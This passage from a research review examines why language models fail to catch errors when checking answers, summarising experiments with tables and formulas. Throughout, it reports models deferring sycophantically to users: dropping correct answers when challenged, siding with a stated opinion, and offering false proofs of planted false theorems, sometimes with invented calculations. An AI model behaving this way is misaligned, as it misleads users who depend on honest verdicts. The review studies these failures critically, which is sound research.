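Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. People who write these examples usually give a polished solution rather than one that makes a mistake and corrects it. In several common datasets for models without reasoning training, the median example contained no correction markers, such as "wait", "but" or "however". In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 markers, respectively.

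To test this account, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets. The blind spot fell from 83% to 9% on the trivial questions and from 97% to 35% on the solutions with inserted mistakes. More than 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of self-correction rather than the relevant facts. The results are good evidence that such examples can reduce the blind spot, but weaker evidence that their absence caused it, because the examples also taught the model to reason at greater length.

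A further experiment suggests that the turn itself affects whether a model corrects an error. Tsui calculated the average difference between a model's internal states when the error was in its own turn and when it was in the user's. Shifting the states of two small models towards those for the user's turn made them correct more of the errors in their own turn. Appending "Wait" barely moved the states in that direction, so it seems to increase corrections through a different mechanism.

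These results concern errors that someone else inserted into the model's turn. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's turn. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch at least that many and may have had the knowledge to catch more, since a model can fail in the new position for other reasons. Still, the move left about nine in ten errors uncaught, which is far less encouraging than the 64.5% figure.

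### Changing the role label

The two versions in Tsui's test differ in more than apparent authorship. The model has to interrupt itself to correct an error in its own turn, but it can correct a user's error in a new reply. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to isolating the role label. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept only the tasks where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, either with nothing added or with the claim repeated word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a system message marked "memory".

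The table shows the share of cases where the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong, for five of the twelve combinations of model and task. Each row is based on 30 tasks.

| Model and task | Audit only | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
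| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic (reasoning) | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

In ten of the twelve combinations, at least one of the new positions raised the rate by a statistically significant amount, and the best position in each of those ten raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two combinations, including one with gpt-oss-20B, started from high rates that left less room for improvement.

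Repeating the claim also draws attention to it, which could help regardless of the label. For Qwen2.5 72B on arithmetic, a copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. A copy set off by neutral markers, with no role attached, brought the rate to between 33% and 40%, and the "memory" message brought it to 70%. So the role and the separation from the surrounding text both contributed a good deal. The word "memory" also helped, since a nonsense word in the same kind of system message worked less well.

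Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that the role label matters more than the word "Wait", since a user's message without the word usually did at least as well as one with it. This does not overturn Tsui's result, because Tsui added "Wait" to the model's own turn, where no change of role could have produced the improvement.

Their measure also covers only part of self-correction. Models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the false claim, so the new positions did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers. A verifier that must judge a specific answer cannot ignore it, and relabelling may help it less.

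That difference may also explain why models in these two experiments corrected fewer inserted errors when the errors were in the assistant's turn, while Khullar and colleagues often found no bias when they put another model's patch there. Tsui never asked for a check, and Chen, Su and colleagues asked for one without naming the claim, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked the model to rate a specific patch. The turn a statement appears in seems to strongly influence whether a model starts to question it at all. Once a user asks about the statement directly, the turn matters mainly when the model actually wrote it.

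The same distinction helps explain the conflicting results on reasoning models. Tsui found that these models have a small or even negative blind spot. They have learned to interrupt themselves, which makes them more likely to start a check but doesn't necessarily make them stricter when someone asks for one.

### The user's turn is not neutral

Moving an answer from the model's turn to the user's turn changes who appears to have written it. In a reversed version of their experiment, Chen, Su and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5 72B used a false value in its final answer to arithmetic problems it had previously solved. It did so in 83.3% of cases when the value appeared in its own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when the value came from a user, a tool or the "memory" message. Adding a sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate for the memory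 message to 70%.

*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) reports the opposite, that models are more likely to accept misinformation from the user's turn than from the assistant's. The kind of claim may explain the difference. A model can recalculate 5 × 16 whoever proposes the answer, but it may give more weight to the user's word on a factual claim it cannot work out for itself. A verifier that would have accepted a wrong answer as its own could then accept it because it appears to come from the user.

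## Does the user's opinion reach the check?

A user can influence a check by stating a view before the model judges an answer, for instance "I think it's India, is that right?", or by objecting to the verdict and asking the model to judge again. Most experiments on these influences measure how models answer questions rather than how they grade finished answers. They are still relevant because a model checking an answer in an ordinary chat receives the same kinds of opinions and objections.

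### An opinion next to the question

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They asked each question neutrally, then repeated it with a suggestion from either the user or a Stanford professor. The suggestion was always a wrong answer that the model had not chosen under the neutral prompt. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how often they switched from a right answer to the suggested one.

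| Model | User's suggestion, answer only | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, answer only | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
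| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning made five of the six models less likely to follow a suggestion, and in Qwen2.5 it cut the rate by at least three-quarters. In the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning roughly doubled how often the model gave up a correct answer for the user's.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the suggestion. When Llama reasoned, it moved to an option that was neither its neutral answer nor the suggested one in about a third of cases, compared with less than 5% without reasoning. Feng and colleagues regard these moves as independent reasoning, but they could also mean that Llama's answers become less stable when it reasons. An unstable model will sometimes choose the user's option by chance, so reasoning may protect Llama from the user's influence better than the table suggests. Instability is a poor explanation for Claude's results,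 since Claude chose such an option in only about 4% of cases.

Feng and colleagues also examined the three open models' reasoning when they agreed with the suggestion. On questions with known answers, the reasoning most often supported another option or none at all, and the models then suddenly adopted the suggested one. Less often, the models miscalculated or invented a fact. In one example, Qwen2.5 worked out that the sum of two squares was 2 and then chose the user's answer, 12.5. On moral dilemmas, the models tended to list only the advantages of the user's choice.

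These justifications are hard to spot from their style, because the reasoning had much the same length, sentence structure and tone with or without a suggestion. Reasoning that overcame a suggestion usually did not mention it. A reader could catch the most common failure by checking whether the conclusion follows from the steps. It is less clear how many of the calculation errors the suggestion caused, since models also miscalculate under neutral prompts and Feng and colleagues did not classify those errors for comparison.

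### Settling a bet

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, came closer to a verification task by having four models settle bets. For each of 100 factual questions, the models saw a right and a wrong answer, one held by the user and the other by a friend, and had to say who had won. The user was right half the time. The table shows how often each model sided with the user. Its first column averages over the two possible orders of the answers.

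| Model | User right | User wrong, user's answer first | User wrong, user's answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.0% | 12.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 17.9% | 24.5% |
| Mistral Large | 84.6% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.8% | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Gemini and GPT-4o favoured the user, but Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. Claude picked the right winner 96.6% of the time when the friend was right and 82.8% when the user was. Ben Natan and Tsur speculate that training for fairness makes some models overcompensate when agreeing with the user would harm someone else.

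That preference for the friend disappeared when nobody stood to lose. In two more experiments, the prompt contained a single answer, and the user asked either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" All four models said yes more often to the user's own answer, although for one the difference was within the margin of error. Verification requests usually resemble these experiments more than the bet, because nobody else loses if the model approves a wrong answer.

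All four models were also more likely to side with the user when the user's answer came last, and Gemini's false acceptance rate nearly doubled. This could add to the effect of a challenge, because the user's objection always comes after the model's answer.

The significance tests in this experiment make the results look more certain than they are. Ben Natan and Tsur ran every prompt 50 times and treated the runs as independent, but they had set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Most repeats would have produced the same verdict, so the evidence comes from 100 questions rather than thousands of separate judgements.

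### "Right?" and "maybe?"

Small changes in how a user phrases a question can also change the verdict. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), 106 models gave yes-or-no answers about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The user asked a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), sought confirmation ("Luna is the better choice, right?") or sounded unsure ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). Parikh tested both options in every decision, so that a model's own preference would cancel out, and varied how the prompt presented the choice. The table shows how often the models said yes.

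| How the prompt put the choice | Neutral question | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names given | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Under every wording, nearly all the models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Part of the difference may come from what the words mean, since a model can accept without contradiction that either name might be the better one.

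The effect of "right?" has changed over time. Under the first wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with "right?" than with the neutral question, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Among Claude models, the difference went from +7 points for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

However, the newer models still tend to defer to the user's preference when it is stated outright. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna, which happens to share the cat's name, agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" but 48 points more often after the user had settled on a choice. A sycophancy test that relies on "right?" would therefore greatly understate how deferential such models are.

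Parikh also tested open models at successive stages of training. None of the base models agreed noticeably more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but the finished versions did, by 10 to 28 points. This adds to Yao and colleagues' evidence that later training creates some forms of deference.

Neither cat name is wrong, so agreeing with the user in this experiment is not an error. Models may defer less when a question has a right answer. But the results show that the wording of a request can affect a verdict even when it adds no information about the choice. A developer who tests a verifier with one fixed prompt could therefore misjudge how it will respond to users.

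### Proving what is false

A user can also imply an opinion by asking for a proof, which suggests that the statement is true. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used such requests to test models on 501 false theorems. They had GPT-5 mini alter problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the altered versions. For example, one original problem asked for a proof that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asked for a proof that it has none.

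Petrov and colleagues counted a response as sycophantic if the model failed to notice the flaw and offered a proof. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the eleven models, at 28.5%. Gemini 3 Pro followed at 33.1%, and DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest rate, at 70.1%.

Some of these failures may come from a lack of ability. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version in 47.2% of cases where it had failed to solve the original and in 20.8% where it had succeeded. The lower figure is better evidence of deference, because in those cases the model had shown it could do the mathematics. Most of the other models showed a similar difference, but gpt-oss-120B accepted false theorems at nearly the same rate either way (41.1% and 43.4%).

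Petrov and colleagues tried to rule out sincere mistakes by asking the small model Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each false theorem, which was a true statement. It attempted the proof 97.7% of the time. They conclude that the prompt determines which side the model argues for. That is fair, but it doesn't establish that Qwen knew which side was true, since a model that didn't know would also attempt whichever proof the user requested. Asking neutrally whether each theorem was true would have been a better test of whether Qwen knew.

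### A false theorem of the model's own

Petrov and colleagues also made the false theorem appear to be the model's own work. The user first asked for a new theorem, and the researchers replaced the model's reply with one of the false theorems. The user then asked the model to prove it. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B behaved much as before, but the weaker models offered false proofs up to 15.6 percentage points more often than when the theorem came from the user. Petrov and colleagues call this "self-sycophancy". Because the user still asks for a proof, apparent authorship adds to the pressure from the user rather than replacing it.

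Checking their own proofs only partly helped the models. In one system, Qwen3-4B wrote a solution and then repeatedly verified and revised it, which lowered its rate of false proofs from 55.5% to 43.1%. When the prompts also warned the solver and the verifier about sycophancy, the rate fell to 32.1%. In another system, the model wrote four responses and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. This lowered the rate by only 5.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.4 points for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The four responses often included one that had not accepted the false theorem, but the model picked a false proof anyway.

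*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a newer model. Its benchmarks test models on grading solutions that include images and on solving artificial problems that contradict themselves. On the contradictory problems, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting was sycophantic in 36.03% of cases. Excluding problems beyond its ability raised the figure to 70.24%, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for these failures. Further training on human preferences increased sycophantic failures, while adjusting the models' internal states reduced them. The rate for contradictory problems may not apply to grading, which is the more direct test of a verifier.

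Competition problems are also easier than research, where users may not know which statements are true. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics platform MathArena, describes BrokenArXiv, a test that draws on new research papers. It uses only false statements that someone had plausibly proposed before, such as a conjecture that one of those research papers disproves. The prompt asks the model to "attempt to" prove the statement, which presupposes its truth less strongly than a plain request for a proof.

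### Asking the model to look again

Early research tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, called this intrinsic self-correction, meaning the model gets no outside help. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again using the review. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy before any review, after one review and after two.

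| Model | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% / 75.1% / 74.7% | 75.8% / 38.1% / 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% / 91.5% / 89.0% | 82.0% / 79.5% / 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% / 88.0% / 90.0% | 84.0% / 81.5% / 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% / 43.5% / 36.5% | 64.0% / 37.5% / 36.5% |

No model improved, and GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on common-sense questions after a single review. GPT-4 Turbo answered only 200 questions of each kind, so its small losses could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning is correct. They also suggest that asking a model to review its answer can push it towards a different one, especially when the other options look plausible.

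The wording of the request also affected accuracy. After one review, Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify whether the answer was correct and explain.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Most of that gain came from knowing which answers to leave alone, since replacing only the wrong ones with random guesses would have worked nearly as well. Each question has five options, so up to two random guesses among the untried options would fix half of the errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

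### The FlipFlop experiment

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, studied what happens when a user prompts a model to recheck its answer by challenging it. In their FlipFlop experiment, ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer without offering evidence. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

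The five challenges differed in how strongly they implied that the answer was wrong. The table gives the average results for each. The last two columns show discrimination and threshold, calculated with the earlier formulas by counting an unchanged answer as accepted and a changed one as rejected.

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) | *d*′ | *c* |
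|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 | 0.33 | −0.51 |
| User with a PhD in linguistics disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

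Stronger challenges made the models much more willing to abandon an answer, but barely better at choosing which answers to abandon. Discrimination (*d*′) stayed between about 0.3 and 0.4, while the threshold for keeping an answer moved from lenient to strict. The rates pool ten models and seven tasks, so *d*′ is approximate and may be too low for the better models. Even so, the user's disagreement seems mainly to have pressured the models to change their answers and done little to make them check more carefully.

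Claude 1.3 changed 61.6% of its answers and lost 35.1 points of accuracy, whereas GPT-4 changed 12.8% and lost 6.4. Laban and colleagues trained the small model Mistral 7B on artificial conversations of this kind, which cut its accuracy loss by 60%.

These models are now old, but newer ones can behave the same way. In a small test by Feng and colleagues, a user told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they didn't think its answer was right and asked whether it was sure. On 100 questions with known answers, its accuracy fell from 81% to 75% when it gave only answers and from 88% to 60% when it reasoned first. o3-mini hardly changed its answers.

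*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly but frequently abandoned established science when users disagreed (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). The high score on neutral questions suggests that the models usually had the knowledge to answer correctly when they gave in to users.

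### How a model can be both lenient and yielding

Models approve most of their own wrong answers when asked to check them, yet give up many right ones when a user objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) examined both tendencies in one experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. In the main version, Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. It then received advice that the prompt attributed to another model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, before making a final choice. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could control whether the advice agreed with Gemma, contradicted it or contained no answer.

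Kumaran and colleagues also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer. Gemma changed its choice 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced it. It never abandoned a visible answer unless the advice contradicted it. They compare this to choice-supportive bias in people, who tend to favour an option because they have already chosen it.

Contrary advice had a disproportionate effect in the other direction. An ideal reasoner would follow Bayes' theorem. Write *p* for the model's confidence in its first answer and *q* for the adviser's accuracy. With two options, its confidence after contrary advice should be

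*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

By Bayes' rule, a model that is 80% sure of its answer should be 63% sure after an adviser with 70% accuracy contradicts it, so it should keep the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that models departed from this rule by giving contradictory advice much more weight than supporting advice.

Together, these tendencies can explain the apparent contradiction. When a model checks an answer that it can see in its own turn, seeing the answer makes the model more likely to keep it, and it has no objection to weigh against it. An objection gives the model a reason to change the answer, and the model overreacts to it. In terms of signal detection, the visible answer raises the threshold for changing and the objection lowers it. Neither need make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

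This account does not explain every case of leniency, since VeriMap's verifiers accepted most of their own wrong answers even in fresh contexts. But pressure from a user could also have made these verifiers stricter without making them more accurate.

Whether to call this behaviour sycophancy also depends on the source of the advice. Gemma overreacted to advice from another model, not from its user, so capitulation may come partly from a general sensitivity to contradiction and only partly from a tendency to please the user. Researchers could separate the two by attributing the same objection to the user in one conversation and to another model or a tool in another.

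### Why a changed answer is not a correction

A model that changes its answer after a challenge may have corrected a mistake, abandoned a right answer, or swapped one wrong answer for another. Even an unchallenged model can change its answer because of randomness or a slight difference in the prompt, so Kumaran and colleagues included a baseline in which Gemma saw neither its first answer nor any advice.

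Whether changes help overall depends on four quantities. Write *a* for the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c*ᵣ for the share of right answers it changes, *w* for the share of wrong answers it changes and *r* for the share of those changed wrong answers that become right. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*wr* − *ac*ᵣ.

In the FlipFlop experiment, GPT-4 lost accuracy overall even though it changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones. Its initial accuracy was 88.4%, so changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9.2 points, while changing wrong ones could have raised it by at most 3.5. To avoid a net loss, it would have had to change wrong answers at least 7.6 times as often as right ones. A stronger model would need an even higher ratio, because a larger share of its answers is right to begin with.

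The same accounting reveals problems in a study by Jittham, who challenged six models' verdicts on the hotel reviews by telling the models that the opposite verdict was correct. GPT-4.1 initially called 7.5% of the reviews deceptive, and it changed 15.5% of its verdicts after the challenge. At most 7.5% of its verdicts could have changed from "deceptive" to "truthful", so at least 8% must have changed the other way. The share of "truthful" verdicts should therefore have fallen, but Jittham reports that it rose from 92.5% to 96.5%.

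The averages are also inconsistent. Jittham reports that 19.4% of verdicts changed from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which implies a loss of 13.3 points in accuracy, but the reported loss is 6.3 points. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the study cannot support a conclusion about how much a challenge harms accuracy or increases truth-bias.

A changed answer can still be a useful sign of doubt. At the rates in the FlipFlop experiment, GPT-4 would have kept about 87% of its answers when challenged. About 90.7% of those would have been right, compared with 88.4% of all its answers before the challenge. Discarding the changed answers, or sending them to another checker, would have produced a verifier gain of about 2.3 points. Accepting the new answers instead lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

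## Why would the same model miss the same error twice?

A second look can catch an error in solving an equation, the earlier example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. Solving *x*³ − 4*x*² − 7*x* + 10 = 0 takes some algebra, but testing whether 5 is a root takes only arithmetic: 125 − 100 − 35 + 10 = 0. Testing 4 gives −18, so 4 is not a root. A model that made a mistake while solving the equation has no particular reason to make another when checking the answer, because substitution takes different steps.

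Sudoku is also easier to check than to solve, because a solver may have to try many combinations, whereas a checker only has to look for repeated digits. *Mind the Gap* (2024) tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. The models that improved by checking their own solutions raised their accuracy by 50% to 300%, a bigger improvement than in mathematics. Smaller models tended not to improve, perhaps because even applying the rules takes more reasoning than they can manage.

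The advantage disappears when the verifier repeats the generator's work. Lu and colleagues give matrix multiplication as a task where checking offers no shortcut. Multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results is in fact a shortcut, but it doesn't help a verifier that multiplies the matrices again. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers tended to write their own solution and compare it with the one they were judging. On harder problems, their solutions contained more mistakes, which led them to reject correct answers. In the hard group, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved such a mistake.

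Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it, even though a model needs to know which country grows the most rice to check the answer "India". In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". The models learned to judge statements of these facts before they could produce the facts. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

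At some stage of learning a fact, a model can therefore catch an error about it that the model would still make itself. With less exposure to the fact, it can neither answer correctly nor catch the error, and with more, it stops making the error. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same stages on real data. Stock prices were best known to the models, followed by basketball scores and then winning lottery numbers.

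These results are encouraging for self-verification, but the wrong statements in the tests were plausible alternatives that the researchers supplied. A model may find it harder to reject the wrong answer it would have given. Davidson and colleagues also found that recognition failed after they trained the models on a new answer to an old question. The models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted both as correct. Nothing in the new training text indicated that the old answer was now false.

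### The value of one check

Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right answers, which is 57. If the verifier also accepts 71% of the wrong answers, the average in VeriMap, it accepts 28.4 of the 40. Then 66.7% of the accepted answers are right, a verifier gain of 6.7 points over the generator's 60%. If the false acceptance rate is 20%, the verifier accepts only 8 wrong answers, so 87.7% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 27.7 points. The gain is zero if the verifier accepts wrong answers at the same 95% rate as right ones.

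In the symbols used earlier, *a* is the generator's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers accepted and *f* the false acceptance rate. The share of accepted answers that are right is

*at* / [*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*].

The same result is simpler as odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds after the check = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (*t* / *f*).

In the example, the odds that an answer is right start at 60/40 = 1.5. A false acceptance rate of 71% multiplies them by 1.34, and a rate of 20% multiplies them by 4.75. The example overstates the benefit of VeriMap's verifiers, which accepted only 81.4% of right answers on average. At their rates, a check would raise the accuracy from 60% to about 63%.

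### The value of more checks

If further checks were independent of the first, each would multiply the odds again. With three independent checks that each accept 71% of wrong answers, only 0.71³ = 36% of wrong answers would pass all three.

Now suppose the model has a blind spot and always accepts 60% of its wrong answers. It accepts each of the others with a probability of 27.5% per check. One check still accepts 71% of the wrong answers (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.275), but 61% pass all three checks (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.275³). A developer who measured only a single check could not tell the two situations apart.

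The table continues the example. It assumes that an answer has to pass every check, and that a right answer has an independent 95% chance of passing each one.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers accepted, independent | Wrong answers accepted, blind spot | Accuracy of accepted answers, independent | Accuracy of accepted answers, blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
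| 2 | 50.4% | 63.0% | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| 3 | 35.8% | 60.8% | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 18.0% | 60.1% | 86.5% | 65.9% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 60.0% | 96.5% | 59.9% |

With the blind spot, accuracy peaks after two checks, and after ten it is slightly below the generator's accuracy without any checks. Each check removes some of the errors the model can catch, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it always accepts. The second check accepts 89% of the wrong answers that reach it, and the third accepts 97%. Each check also rejects a few more right answers.

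Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, derives a general limit of this kind. Write *c* for the share of wrong answers that lie in a blind spot common to all the verifiers, *s* for the probability that a verifier catches any other wrong answer, and *m* for the number of verifiers. If rejected errors disappear or get repaired without introducing new ones, the share of all answers that are wrong and remain in use is

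(1 − *a*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)ᵐ].

As *m* grows, the last term approaches zero, but (1 − *a*)*c* remains. In the example, *c* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.725, so 24% of all answers stay wrong however many times the model checks them. To get below 24%, a developer has to make the blind spot smaller.

A real model is unlikely to divide its errors so neatly into those it always accepts and those it often catches. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) lets the probability of acceptance vary from one error to the next. In one example, half of the answers start out right, the verifier accepts 30% of errors on average and never rejects a right answer, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. Five independent checks would leave 0.2% of the accepted answers wrong, but the correlated checks leave 4.7%. After ten checks, the figures are about 0.0006%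 and 1.8%. Even moderate correlation therefore makes extra checks much less useful than they would be if they were independent.

Han tested this theory only on simulated data, but it suggests a measurement that developers could make. They would collect a model's own wrong answers, ask the verifier about each one at least twice with some randomness switched on, and calculate how strongly the verdicts correlate. The correlation would be zero for independent checks and 0.61 in the blind-spot example above. Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding the limit takes dozens, because with fewer, an error that the verifier accepts 97% of the time looks almost the same as one it always accepts.

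There is some evidence that a model tends to make similar errors each time it answers a question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the question set, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from two different models. Correlated answers need not lead to equally correlated verdicts, but they will tend to if the verifier solves the problem again.

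Errors that a verifier misses are also missing from any statistics that rely on it. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o mini check a small Qwen model's solutions to school mathematics problems, replaced each rejected solution with a stronger answer, and trained the small model on the replacements over several rounds. By the verifier's judgement, the error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3%, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The exact changes in the error rate over the rounds come from a single training run, but the gap is too large to be an accident of that run.

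### Better models make less obvious errors

Blind spots may not shrink as models improve, because the generator improves along with the verifier. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its errors the verifiers caught. For example, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B.

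Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of errors the generators made. Weaker generators often contradicted themselves or made other mistakes visible on the surface. Stronger ones might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the finished solution looked sound. A separate model that classified the errors found fewer surface errors in stronger generators' work.

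Problem difficulty probably doesn't explain the result, even though stronger generators tend to fail on harder problems. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers caught errors. But mistakes in the answer keys could exaggerate the trend. If the key is wrong, a right answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it counts as having missed one. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong generator's supposed errors, because it makes fewer real ones.

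Rajput and colleagues found the same trend with GPT-4o mini as a fixed verifier. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The rates for the three largest models were too close to rank.

Zhou and colleagues found that models that solved more problems generally judged solutions more accurately. In self-verification, this could compensate for a stronger model's errors being less obvious. But on hard mathematics problems, which most models failed, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% however capable the verifier was. A strong model's own errors fall mostly on hard problems, so greater ability may improve self-verification least where errors are most likely.

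### Missing knowledge

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question may also be unable to recognise a wrong one. To test this, Jin and colleagues took wrong answers from VeriMap and gave the same model the image and question again without showing it the first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it.

Of 1,503 wrong answers, a second attempt with the proposed answer hidden was right in only 8.3% of cases. It repeated the same error in 75.7% and made a different or unclear one in the remaining 16.0%. If seeing the proposed answer had been the main obstacle, hiding it should have led to far more right answers.

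Having the model solve the question again was also a poor way to verify its answers. When Jin and colleagues accepted an answer if the model's second attempt agreed with it, the false acceptance rate averaged about 90% over the five datasets, compared with 73% for direct verification. Balanced accuracy fell from 55.5% to 52.6%. Agreement between two attempts is weak evidence that an answer is right if the model repeats most of its errors.

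A model can repeat an error even when it has the knowledge to avoid it. If it runs without randomness, it will give the same answer to an identical prompt whatever else it knows. Models also correct some errors in the user's turn but miss the same errors in their own, so missing knowledge can't be the only cause. However, Tsui found that moving a model's natural errors to the user's turn exposed at most about one in ten of them.

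In another experiment, Jin and colleagues supplied the relevant knowledge directly in some prompts. They asked five models to verify statements about the position of a marked region in a medical image, such as whether its centre was left or right of the middle. Some prompts included the coordinate that determined the answer, others included the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant, and the rest included neither. The models were correct in 57.3% of cases with the relevant coordinate, 44.3% with the irrelevant one and 48.3% with neither.

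Giving the models the relevant fact clearly helped, which suggests that they had been missing it. But even with the coordinate in the prompt, only 60.4% of their clear verdicts were right, compared with 50% for guessing. These models often failed to use the deciding fact after receiving it, so supplying missing knowledge would not be enough to make them reliable verifiers.

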